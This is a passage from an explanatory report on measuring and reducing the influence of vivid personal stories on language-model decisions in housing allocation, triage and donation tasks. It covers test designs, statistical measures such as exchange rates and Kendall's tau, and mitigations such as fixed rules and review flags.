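One experiment could separate most of these causes. It would start with two base models that favour named victims to different degrees. Researchers would tune each of them on two datasets containing the same advice, one written warmly and the other plainly. They would then give every version, including the untuned ones, the test results for Northfield and Southgate, first alone and then with the newspaper article. As a control, they would replace the article with a dull passage of the same length that repeats the words of the question. The possible causes predict different results:

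| Cause | What should happen to the shift towards Southgate |
|---|---|
| Copied habits | It appears before tuning and differs between the two base models |
| Warmth training | It is larger after the warm dataset, whichever base model is used |
| Surface relevance | The dull passage produces as large a shift as the article |
| Weak use of numbers | It changes when the same figures appear in another format |
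| Emotion-like states | It shrinks when researchers suppress the emotion vectors and leave the text alone |
| Learned rules | It depends on whether the article mentions traits such as race |

If models tend to overreact in general, the dull passage would also sway them, so the researchers would need a second control passage about something unrelated. Base models often fail to answer in the required format, but researchers can compare the probabilities they assign to "Northfield" and "Southgate" as the next word. The experiment requires models with public weights because it involves retraining them and altering their internal activity. Outside researchers could not run all of it on Claude or GPT.

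## How to measure the weight a system gives to a story

A hospital, charity or agency can measure how much stories sway a system without knowing the cause and without access to the model's weights. It only needs to send the system invented cases and record the choices. Suppose a housing agency has one supported place to offer and ranks households by a priority score from 0 to 20, where a higher score means greater need. The test shows the system two households at a time and varies the text in their notes. (The agency and its figures are invented.)

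### Writing the cases

The prompt should contain both households' indicators and scores, so that a failed search cannot explain a wrong choice, as it could in the lead study. It should also state the rule, for example that the place goes to the household with the higher score and that a current threat of violence adds four points. Otherwise the models may follow a different policy from the one the researchers had in mind, as they may have done in St. Louis.

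If the prompt does not set the policy, the policy depends on which model the agency uses. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the cases from the ChatGPT Health study and asked models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. They used the answers to calculate how many unnecessary referrals each model treated as equivalent to one missed emergency. (A model with a ratio of ten should refer anyone whose probability of needing emergency care is above 1/11, or about 9%.) When the prompt did not set a ratio, the implied ratio varied substantially between models, and between reasoning settings of the same model.

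The agency then writes pairs in which one household leads by 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 points, and combines each lead with four kinds of text in the other household's notes:

| Text in the lower-scoring household's notes | Correct choice | What a wrong choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Higher score | The system misread or ignored the score |
| Neutral text as long as the story | Higher score | Any extra text can change the choice |
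| Vivid story with no new information | Higher score | An override, if neutral text has less effect |
| Story that mentions a current threat of violence | Lower score if the lead is 1, 2 or 3 points, otherwise higher score | The system gives a relevant fact too little or too much weight |

The neutral text serves as a control, because a model may react to any addition. Li and colleagues used a short description of a town library in their coin-toss experiments, and the agency might describe the office where the household filled in its form. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a simple way to add one thing at a time, which is to append a single phrase, such as a note that the patient needed an interpreter, and leave the symptoms and vital signs unchanged.

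It is hard to write a vivid story that adds no information. If a mother in the story skips meals so that her children can eat, the reader learns something about her income. In the donation experiments, Rokia's full story included her dangerously low weight. The agency should put every such fact in the indicators for all four versions, then ask several caseworkers who did not help write the story whether it changes their view of the household's risk. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses a dataset in which each medical case is written in several patients' voices with one answer key, but the researchers did not have physicians check that the versions were clinically equivalent. If they weren't, some of the answers that changed between versions may have been correct.

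Some pairs should instead have the story in the higher-scoring household's notes. Personal details can make a model discard useful evidence, as in the urn game. A test that checks only for undeserved wins would miss a household that lost its place because of its story.

### Order, names and format

A case's position in the prompt can matter more than its contents. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had models choose between ways of running an emergency department, and the choices depended largely on which option came first. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited hiring, lending and medical triage and found that coming first in the prompt raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four. No effect of race or gender that they measured was clearly larger.

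The agency should present every pair in both orders. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) swapped the order in half of its comparisons, which balances the effect of order on average but doesn't show whether a particular choice would change if the order were reversed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a more thorough procedure that labels the options with random letters, asks the question in several wordings and both orders, and repeats each version. Rotating the households' names as well would prevent the effect of an appealing name from being mistaken for the effect of a story.

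Models often recognise a test when the cases are identical except for one detail. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of an application under different names, then asked in a separate session what the request had been for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they had ranked the four applicants equal every time. When the applications also differed in quality, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time. Lukk found equal splits when only the names differed, but when the requests differed in the cause of the need, the typical model split the money equally only 3% of the time. A test of stories may therefore be less prone to this problem, but the agency should still vary ordinary details such as family size.

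Varying more details risks attaching the stories to weaker cases. Vohra and Ravikiran had a similar problem. Rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the gap between Black and white applicants, with a raw difference of 0.32 rating points, but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. The simplest protection is to attach every kind of text to every pair.

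The test should use the prompt that the agency will use in practice, without telling the model to answer as a study participant would. It should also use separate evaluation, joint evaluation or both, to match what staff will do.

Whether a model sees cases one at a time or together can change the result. In *Narrative over Numbers*, models gave the named child 16 cents more than the statistical victims when they saw one appeal at a time, and $1.19 more when they divided $5 between the two appeals. Lukk found that models rated Black claimants slightly above white ones when they judged requests one at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly below white ones when they judged requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage with five newer models and did not find it. An agency can't predict the effect of the format from someone else's study,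 so it has to test its own system.

### Locating the failure

Choices alone do not show whether the model misread the scores, so the agency should also ask it, in a new conversation, which household has the higher score. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used this kind of check with two observers who disagreed about a fact, one of whom had a better record of accuracy. It also measured how often swapping the records changed a model's choice. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable observer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable observer every time and always changed its choice to match. Claude Opus 4.7 identified that observer almost as often, and its choices shifted by 33 percentage points.

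A model that can't identify the higher score has misread the case. If it can identify the higher score but doesn't choose by it even when the notes are blank, it is ignoring the score or weighing something else. The story has overridden the score only if the model follows the score when the notes are blank or contain neutral text, but departs from it when they contain the story.

A second question, about each household's probability of harm, can show whether a story changed the model's estimate of need or only its choice. If the estimate stays at 10% but the place goes to the household with the story, the model's beliefs about risk are probably not the problem. For this to work, the notes must include a base rate, such as the share of households with the same score that come to harm. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures how fully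 a model uses a base rate by changing the rate and recording how far the answer moves:

slope = change in log-odds of the answer ÷ change in log-odds of the base rate

The slope measures how much the log-odds of the answer (the natural logarithm of its odds) change with the log-odds of the base rate. A slope of 1 is correct, and 0 means that the base rate had no effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, raising the share of engineers from 30% to 70% moved the average answer from 50% to 55%, a slope of about 0.12. If a model's slope is 0.9 with neutral text and 0.4 with a vivid story, the story has made the base rate affect the answer much less, even if it did not favour either household.

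### Systems that search

A system that searches the web needs one more control, because its sources can change between runs. The agency should build a fixed collection of documents and let the system search only that. To show whether a wrong answer came from the search tool or the language model, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection that people had checked, which included documents chosen to mislead.

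In the Northfield and Southgate example, every version of the collection would contain the health department's table. One version would add newspaper articles about poisoned children in Southgate, and another would instead add equally long articles on an unrelated subject, such as Southgate's new bus routes. The unrelated articles are needed because a system might favour Southgate simply for appearing in more documents.

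The agency should run each version twice, once with the table already in the prompt and once with the system searching for it. If the newspaper articles change the allocation only when the system has to search, they are probably keeping the table out of the search results. If they change it even when the table is in the prompt, better search won't remove their effect.

Some commercial products do not let customers restrict the sources. With those products, the agency could test the underlying model with the documents in the prompt, though this would leave out the product's own search and hidden instructions.

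### Reversal rate and exchange rate

The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which adding a narrative makes the model prefer the case with the lower priority score. Suppose that, compared with blank notes, the vivid story reverses the choice in 40 of 200 pairs (20%) and the neutral text does so in 20 (10%). Reporting only the 20% would attribute to the story reversals that almost any text might have caused, or that repeating the question would have produced.

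This measure is easy to explain to a board of trustees, but the result depends on which pairs the agency tests. The same system will produce many reversals if all the pairs have narrow leads and few if all have wide ones.

The exchange rate avoids this problem by expressing the story's influence in points of priority score. The agency fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a choice from the features of the pair. In this invented example, the result is

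log-odds of choosing the needier household = 0.8 × lead − 1.2 × story

where "lead" is the needier household's lead in points, and "story" is 1 if the other household has the vivid story and 0 if its notes are blank. Each point of lead adds 0.8 and the story takes away 1.2, so

exchange rate = 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 points

With a one-point lead and no story, the log-odds are 0.8, which is a 69% chance of choosing the needier household. With the story they are −0.4, which is a 40% chance. The same equation gives the chances for other leads:

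| Lead of the needier household | Chance of being chosen, no story | Chance of being chosen, story in the other household's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69% | 40% |
| 1.5 points | 77% | 50% |
| 3 points | 92% | 77% |
| 5 points | 98% | 94% |

The story cancels a 1.5-point lead in priority score. If neutral text alone causes 0.4 of the 1.2 reduction, the story's content causes the other 0.8, which is equivalent to one point of priority score. When cases are evaluated separately, the agency divides the amount the story adds to a rating by the amount each point of priority score adds.

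The method comes from conjoint experiments, which social scientists use to study preferences. Participants usually choose between profiles, such as two job applicants, whose attributes the researcher has randomised (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) applied this approach to GPT models. The models judged 10,000 random immigration scenarios that varied nine attributes, including education, profession and country of origin, and the study used their answers to estimate how much weight the models gave each one.

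Boresta and colleagues came closest to the calculation above. They had language models choose between emergency department plans that differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. They fitted a logistic model with terms for waiting time, opening hours and presentation order, and used the ratio of the first two coefficients as the trade-off between waiting and opening hours. They then tested whether the logistic model could predict choices on new pairs. Including waiting times and opening hours improved on presentation order alone in only two of the six combinations of language model and role. In the other four, there was little evidence of a trade-off. Nobody appears to have published an exchange rate between a story and a priority score.

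As Li and colleagues point out for their own measure, a ratio cancels out anything that strengthens or weakens both effects equally. This is useful, but it is also the ratio's main danger. Suppose another system's coefficients are 0.1 per point and −0.3 for the story. Its exchange rate is 3 points, twice as high as the first system's, but the story only reduces the chance associated with a one-point lead from 52% to 45%. The exchange rate is high because the system hardly uses the score, not because the story has an especially large effect. The agency should therefore report both coefficients alongside the ratio, so that readers can tell whether the model ignored the number or followed the story.

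If a system always follows the score when the notes are blank, the regression cannot give a finite estimate of the effect of a point. The agency can instead report the largest score lead that the story overcomes.

### How many pairs and how many stories

To have an 80% chance of telling two reversal rates apart at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test needs about

pairs = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

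For rates of 10% and 20%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 pairs. Using the same 200 pairs in every arm usually makes the comparison more precise, because each pair acts as its own control. With four kinds of text and two orders, the test takes 1,600 prompts.

That calculation assumes 200 independent results, and 200 pairs that share one story don't provide them. The story may happen to contain a phrase that the model reacts to strongly. If ρ is the share of the variation in reversals that comes from differences between stories, then

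effective number of pairs = pairs ÷ [1 + (pairs per story − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, 200 pairs built from 100 stories, each used twice, give as much information as about 182 independent pairs. If the 200 pairs use only ten stories, the effective number falls to 69, and with one story it falls to about 10. More trials with that one story would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 10. Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar limit, as GPT-5.2's repeated donations in *Narrative over Numbers* showed.

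The stories should also come from several writers. Lukk wrote 75 templates by hand, so that no model's style would influence the results, and matched them to features of 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns. Lukk acknowledges that one person's wording might still affect the findings. Old case notes, with identifying details changed, would be a good source for an agency. The agency should report the spread between stories as well as the average exchange rate, because an average of 1.5 points could mean that half the stories are worth nothing and the other half are worth three points each.

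If the test finds no effect, the agency should check that the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to their triage rankings and ran the analysis again. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. The agency can do the same by switching a known share of the recorded choices to the household with the story.

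### Consistency and stability

A system might also contradict itself in ways that no average reveals. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend two checks in *Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up to their St. Louis study.

The first looks for circular triads, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can satisfy all three choices. After comparing every pair, the agency counts the triads and calculates

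coefficient of consistency = 1 − (circular triads ÷ largest possible number)

For an odd number of cases n, the largest possible number of circular triads is n(n² − 1)/24, which is 5 for five cases. Suppose A beats every other case, E loses to every other case, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. These comparisons contain one circular triad, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Five cases are too few for a meaningful check, because a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would score 0.5 on average. With 30 cases, the same judge would score about 0.09. Pokharel and colleagues used 30 cases for their initial check, which takes 435 comparisons.

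The second check runs the whole process twice and compares the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings of five cases order two of the ten pairs differently, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Pokharel and colleagues applied both checks to three small models, using the St. Louis questionnaires and 500 emergency department records. They sampled 40% of the possible pairs in each run:

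| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families, consistency | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Families, tau | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Young people, consistency | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Young people, tau | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Emergency patients, consistency | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Emergency patients, tau | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In every dataset, Llama had the most consistent choices and Qwen had the most stable rankings, though Qwen's lead was only about 0.001 for young people and emergency patients. If consistency is low, collecting more comparisons won't remove the contradictions. If consistency is high but tau is low, the agency probably has too few comparisons.

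These rankings are far more stable than those in the earlier St. Louis study, where the correlations between two runs of Llama 3 8B were only 0.13 to 0.25. The new study used the same model and questionnaires, so neither can be the main reason for the earlier instability. The prompt may be, because the new one defines vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years, and the researchers revised it repeatedly to make the answers more consistent. But they also changed how they extracted the decisions, and did not test the changes separately.

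Neither check can detect a judge that is consistently biased, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. A system that ranked households by the length of their notes would score 1 on both. A system that always chose the first household in the prompt would also score 1 on both if the agency always listed households in file order.

The agency can adapt the second check to measure the effect of stories by ranking the same 30 households twice with blank notes and once with stories added to a random half. If the two blank rankings have a tau of 0.90 with each other but only 0.60 with the third, adding the stories has reordered the list much more than chance variation would. Repeating the third ranking with neutral text instead would show how much of the change came from the stories' content.

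## Experiments on reducing the effect

If an agency finds that stories change the order of its list, the easiest thing to change before testing again is the prompt. *Narrative over Numbers* reports four experiments that changed the prompt in the donation task. Because that task involves no priority score, the results are only indirect evidence about overrides.

### Explaining the bias to the model

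In one experiment, some prompts included the lesson that Small and colleagues had given their human participants, with Baby Jessica as the example. The models gave the named child 36 cents more than the statistical victims without the lesson and 54 cents more with it. Gifts to the child stayed the same, while gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents.

This result is nearly the opposite of the human one, although Raiyan describes it as a close replication. People who read the lesson gave much less to Rokia and about the same in response to the statistics. The difference may come from the models' role, which was to answer as a person would. The lesson ends with the remark that statistics "seldom evoke such strong reactions", and a model in that role could take this as a reason to give less in response to statistics.

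The widening may also be partly noise. Two of the other experiments used what should have been the same prompt, also without a lesson, and found gaps of 16 and 17 cents, compared with 36 in this one. Something other than the lesson moved the gap by about as much as the lesson did. It may be an extra question in this experiment about whether the model knew of the identifiable victim effect. If that question was in the same prompt, even the models given no lesson saw the name of the bias before choosing an amount.

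The paper's summary table nevertheless lists teaching as lowering d from 0.35 to 0.19. The 0.19 matches the size of the fall in gifts to the many, which is a different quantity. The dollar amounts imply that d rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. The paper reports that one model, GPT-OSS-20B, did improve, cutting its gifts to the named child without giving less to the many. But this model had not favoured the child in the first donation experiment.

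Warnings also backfired in the urn game, where telling models to treat descriptions as irrelevant made them discard more of the evidence. An agency shouldn't assume that adding a warning about bias to a prompt is harmless.

### Asking for reasoning first

Another experiment added one of three instructions to think step by step before answering:

| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
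|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The result in the second row is surprising because careful thought is supposed to weaken a story's influence. Raiyan suggests that when a model writes step by step, each sympathetic sentence builds on the last. According to the paper, nobody has checked this explanation against the reasoning the models wrote.

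There may not have been much reasoning to check, because the required answer format still put the donation first and the explanation last.

The "ordinary" instruction also steered the model's reasoning. It told the model to think about the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. Only Rokia's letter describes an impact. A model following the instruction could have given her more for that reason, without any build-up of emotion.

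Reasoning about lives saved per dollar closed the gap by raising gifts to the many by 40 cents and gifts to the child by 15 cents. This is a better outcome than the lesson produced in people, because neither gift fell. But the prompt gave no costs or survival rates, so the models could not calculate lives saved per dollar. An average gap near zero can also combine models that favour the child with models that favour the many, as the averages in the first experiment did.

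Raiyan recommends adding this kind of instruction to the prompts of real allocation systems. For some agencies that would replace one error with another, because an instruction to maximise total welfare is a policy that may conflict with their own. A homelessness service that must put the most vulnerable first would break its own rule by following it.

A safer instruction would state the agency's actual rule and make the model write out the relevant figures before it chooses. Writing out the counts largely fixed the models' errors in the coin-toss experiments. Writing out the figures may not be enough when the facts are messier, since neither a step-by-step plan nor extended reasoning closed the gap in emergency triage.

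### Arithmetic and side-by-side comparison

Small and colleagues had reduced gifts to Rokia by having people do sums first. Raiyan gave models either five sums or five questions about feelings, such as how they felt when they imagined a newborn kitten. The named child received $2.84 after the sums and $3.35 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the many hardly differed.

In the paper's summary table, doing sums first cuts d from 0.51 to 0.08, which the paper calls an 84% reduction. But this experiment, like the human one, had no neutral condition, and the starting figure appears to come from models that had just answered the questions about feelings. In the three experiments with no warm-up task, d was about 0.15 in two and more than twice that in the third. The sums may have lowered d a little, or the questions about feelings may have raised it.

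The table also lists side-by-side comparison as halving the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. When models saw one appeal at a time, they gave $2.94 to the named child and $2.78 to the statistical victims. Models that saw both appeals gave $2.85. The 0.07 comes from comparing this figure with the child's $2.94, so it doesn't measure a preference between the two causes. The planned measure was the amount given to the child, but that was $2.47, not $2.85.

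That share comes from a second question, which asked the models to divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund and themselves. The fund received $1.28 and the models kept $1.31. The three averages add up to $5.06, which is more than rounding can explain, so some answers must not have summed to $5. The direct comparison thus widened the gap, whereas people in Kogut and Ritov's experiment preferred the group when they had to choose. The size of the gap is uncertain because the printed prompt always mentions Rokia first and the alternative is a "general fund" whose effect on anyone is vague. Still, the result does not support the advice that showing cases together will protect the larger group.

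### Changing the model's internal activity

If prompt wording is unreliable, a developer with access to the model's weights could try to alter its internal processing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *CogBias*, using standard sets of bias questions. They first gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B additional instructions, such as to rely only on objective facts.

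The instructions were effective at reducing the tendency to pick the first option in survey questions, but they slightly lowered accuracy on judgement questions, by 4.4 points. The judgement questions include tests of base-rate neglect, so they are the group most similar to cases where a model ignores a testing table.

For the internal approach, Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They recorded the activity in Llama and Qwen for both versions, averaged each set and took the difference. This gives a direction in the model's internal activity that should correspond to the bias. While the model answers a new question, the researchers subtract some of it:

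new activity = old activity − α × direction

where α sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

This result is much less impressive given that random directions, used as a control, also reduced bias. The directions derived from the prompts did only 1.6 points better, and a direction from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Most of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model, which could make it respond less to everything, including the biasing detail. Qwen's results fit this explanation, because the settings that best reduced its judgement biases also lowered its score on 25 tests of general ability by 19 points, although Llama's fell by less than one point. The researchers also chose the best of 93 combinations of strength and layer using 100 questions per family, which tends to overstate how well the chosen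 combination works.

One pair of prompts addressed almost exactly the problem in Southgate. Both said that vivid or emotionally striking events are easier to recall, and one added that ease of recall is a poor guide to how common they are. But Huang and colleagues tested that family of prompts by checking whether a model changed its preference between two texts when the texts swapped places, and they never gave the models a vivid story that might sway their answers.

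Igoe and colleagues' results with a version of Qwen3 trained to weigh evidence suggest that further training is more promising than steering, though they tested the model in biology. An agency that buys access to a commercial model usually can't steer it, and would need many cases with known answers to train it.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

Another option is to leave the model as it is and give it a smaller job. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a telephone triage system in which GPT-5.2 never chooses the level of care. It works from a nurse's note of the call:

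1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. A search tool narrows 314 clinical guidelines to a shortlist, and the model picks one.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. Anything the note doesn't mention counts as no.
4. Ordinary code checks the answers from the most urgent level downwards and stops at the first yes. That question's level becomes the recommendation.

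One question, for example, asks about vomit that contains blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The model judges whether each part is true, and the code combines these judgments and applies the exception. Some questions send the case to a more suitable guideline, where the process starts again.

The researchers compared the system with three simpler uses of the same model, on 566 invented cases with 14 possible recommendations:

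| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Correct on a subset of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95% | 2% | 4% | 98% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 4% | 5% | 94% |
| Model searches the web and decides | 50% | 39% | 11% | 38% |
| Model decides alone | 47% | 44% | 10% | 42% |

Five experienced triage nurses were right 94.4% of the time on the subset. The full system was also more consistent than the model alone. When the researchers ran the 50 cases ten times, sorting them into five broad levels of urgency, the full system was right all ten times on 47 cases, compared with 28 for the model alone.

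Showing the model the right guideline raised accuracy from 47% to 90%, and taking the final decision away from it added another five points. A housing office could therefore get much of the benefit by putting its written rule in the prompt. Some of the model's errors without the guideline were probably differences in policy, since nobody had told it, for example, when these guidelines call for an ambulance rather than the emergency department.

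The test also favoured the system, because the company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases and built each one around a single guideline question. On two older sets of cases from other researchers, the full system was right only 41% and 58% of the time. In the first set, over half the errors were failures to give any answer. Clinicians thought many of these cases left out details that a nurse would have asked about.

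In the 566 cases, the writers left out names, occupations and details of the patient's culture or income. The result therefore shows that a model can pick facts out of plain notes, but it provides little evidence about notes that include a distressing account of a family.

A story could still get in through the yes-or-no questions. A model that has read about a child crying all night may be readier to answer yes to "Is the pain severe?", and with this rule a single yes at a high level settles the case. Suppose a guideline has 30 questions above the correct level, and a vivid note gives each an independent 1% chance of a false yes. The chance of at least one is

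1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

so more than a quarter of such patients would receive too urgent a recommendation. On the plain notes, the system did this in only 2% of cases. An agency could measure the difference by adding the vivid and neutral texts from its own test to the same notes and comparing the answers to each question. It would then know which answer the story had changed, and could reword that question or give it to a person. A model that produces only a ranking offers no such clue.

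### The case for keeping the decision outside the model

In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a language model should translate a person's request into a query and put the result into words, while a separate model trained on the organisation's records does the reasoning. They consider this division of labour necessary in principle.

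Their central argument is that a description leaves out some of the data, and that no model can recover what the description omits. They put a lower limit on the error:

chance of error ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

Here m is the number of possible answers, and η is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after reading the description. Suppose newspaper coverage leaves 32 of 136 neighbourhoods equally likely to have the most lead poisoning. That is 5 bits of uncertainty, so any model that relies on the coverage will be wrong at least 4/log₂(135), or 57%, of the time. A larger model can't do better, because the formula doesn't depend on the model.

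This is a good argument against ranking neighbourhoods from newspapers, but it does not apply once the testing table is in the prompt, because no uncertainty remains and the limit falls below zero. The formula is undefined for a choice between two districts because it divides by log₂(1), which is zero.

Vandeventer and colleagues reply that real records are often too large for a prompt, and that a model's prior habits still come from prose. Neither point is a serious obstacle for 136 neighbourhoods and four indicators. Their stronger reply is about accountability. A family refused housing may ask why, and the agency should be able to repeat the calculation, get the same answer and trace it to particular records. A language model's written explanation can't guarantee any of this.

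The paper offers one deployed test from network security as evidence. A system examined 58 days of recorded traffic from Los Alamos National Laboratory for signs of an intruder moving between computers. A specialised model chose each step of the investigation, and a language model wrote the report. The system caught 87% of the attacks, and 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks. But the researchers compared it with other specialised detectors, so the result doesn't show that a language model would have decided worse. One of the paper's three authors helped build the system, and all three belong to a company that develops the kind of model they recommend.

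They accept that a language model that hands the calculation to another program can meet their requirements, provided that program's results are traceable. For lead test kits, the program could be a spreadsheet that sorts districts by a published score, so a newspaper article couldn't affect their order.

### What a fixed rule gets wrong

The code can't fix a flawed score either. If the formula counts public insurance twice or misses domestic violence, the code will repeat the mistake for every household. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a review of 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries, in which even the most accurate programme failed to reach 44% of the people it was meant for.

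AllotNet is an attempt to base the rule on many people's judgements instead of one official's. Volunteers decide how to divide scarce aid in a series of invented dilemmas, and a small model estimates how much weight they give to each of seven criteria. A separate written formula converts a household's intake form into scores on the same criteria. A planner then spends the budget, and a human reviews the results. Anyone with the full specification can read the weights directly, but Nowak is keeping the names of the criteria secret until August 2030 so that future volunteers don't know what the study is measuring.

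So far the volunteers are almost all simulated. Nowak generated 5.6 million sessions from a population with known preferences to test whether the model could recover those preferences, and it ranked the seven criteria in the right order. This is a sensible check on the method, but it can't show what real people value. Only 12 people had answered any dilemmas by the time of the paper, and Nowak excluded their answers as test traffic.

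Using volunteers' real answers might reintroduce the effect of narrative. Every person in the dilemmas has a name and a sentence or two of history. If volunteers favour people with more moving histories, the model could build that preference into its weights and apply it to households that have no story. The study presents some dilemmas in two ways with the same numbers, which should help to detect this.

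The simulation also shows a fixed rule producing an odd result without any narrative. Of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores, only 384 received a plan. The planner looks for the most improvement per dollar, and large families cost more to help:

| Household | Rank by need, out of 400,000 | Share of basic monthly costs it cannot meet | Basic monthly costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
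| A | 4 | 82% | $78.50 | $32.10 a month |
| B | 281 | 97% | $271.97 | nothing |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | $106.13 | $5.90 a month |

Nowak points this out and traces it to the planner's objective. Being able to trace a result this way is an advantage of explicit rules, because an agency that disliked the result could change the objective and see exactly who would gain or lose. Finding out why a language model had passed over household B would be much harder.

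AllotNet's governing principle allows the system to build a queue for review but not to reject anyone on its own. This protects people less than it seems to. In the simulation, 272,508 households couldn't meet their basic costs, and the budget covered plans for 109,650. If a reviewer approves the queue as it stands, the other 162,858 get nothing, even without a formal rejection.

### Being heard

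In the World Vision piece, nobody can tell Alifa's family why they are not on the list or how to appeal. The piece recommends that no algorithm make the final decision on a family's aid, and that families be able to challenge decisions in practice. A system that ignores all prose makes both harder, because the family's own account may be the only source of the missing fact.

The telephone triage system counts anything unmentioned as a no, which has a similar drawback. It records the same answer when a nurse forgets to ask about chest pain as when the patient has none. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with a third answer, "unknown", which would prompt a question to the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

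Having a person check the system's decisions may not reduce the effect, because the person may be easier to sway than the system. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

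The explanations did not make people more accurate, but people who saw the neutral ones followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. A further analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, but this is weaker evidence because Marusich and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance.

Since a neutral explanation was enough to produce the effect, toning down the language may not prevent it. The participants were online volunteers judging strangers' grades and incomes, and a trained caseworker might be harder to persuade. But the volunteers learned after every decision whether they had been right, while a caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may never find out. Reviewers should probably see the indicators and the original notes and form a view before they read the model's justification.

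### Letting a story trigger a review

A system can use a household's story to prompt a second look without letting it affect the ranking. In the housing agency's case, code would rank households by the priority score alone. The language model would read the notes only to find facts that the questionnaire didn't ask about and that might change the risk. When it found one, it would copy out the sentence and flag the case for a second look.

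A caseworker then checks whether the fact is true. If the violent former partner has found the address, the caseworker records a current threat of violence, the agency's rule adds four points, and the code ranks everyone again. Any other household with the same threat gets the same four points, even if its notes are dull. If the notes describe only a mother's exhaustion and a child's drawings, the caseworker has nothing to enter and the rank stays the same.

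This limits the reviewer as well as the model. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they were free to overrule it. Here the caseworker can correct a fact but can't move a household up because its case feels different. However, an exceptional fact that the rule doesn't cover can't affect the decision until someone adds it to the rule. In the meantime, the agency could let a senior official make exceptions, with a written reason, and review them every few months.

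The agency would also have to hold its one vacancy until it had checked every flagged household close enough to the top of the list for a correction to change who gets the place. If it filled the vacancy on Monday and checked the flags on Thursday, the review would come too late for a flagged household to get the place.

No one has published an experiment testing this arrangement on cases with stories, but the agency could test the flags with the same four kinds of text as before. The mention of a threat should raise a flag nearly every time. A vivid story that adds no information should raise a flag no more often than the neutral text. Otherwise, families with moving stories will take up most of the caseworkers' time.

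Flags also depend on which dangers someone wrote down. Suppose 100 households have long notes and 100 have short ones, and in each group ten face a danger that the questionnaire missed. If the long notes mention eight of these dangers and the short notes mention two, even a system that flags every danger in the notes will find four times as many in the first group. The agency can reduce this difference by phoning a random sample of the households with no flag and asking them directly. If the calls repeatedly reveal the same danger, the agency should add it to the questionnaire.
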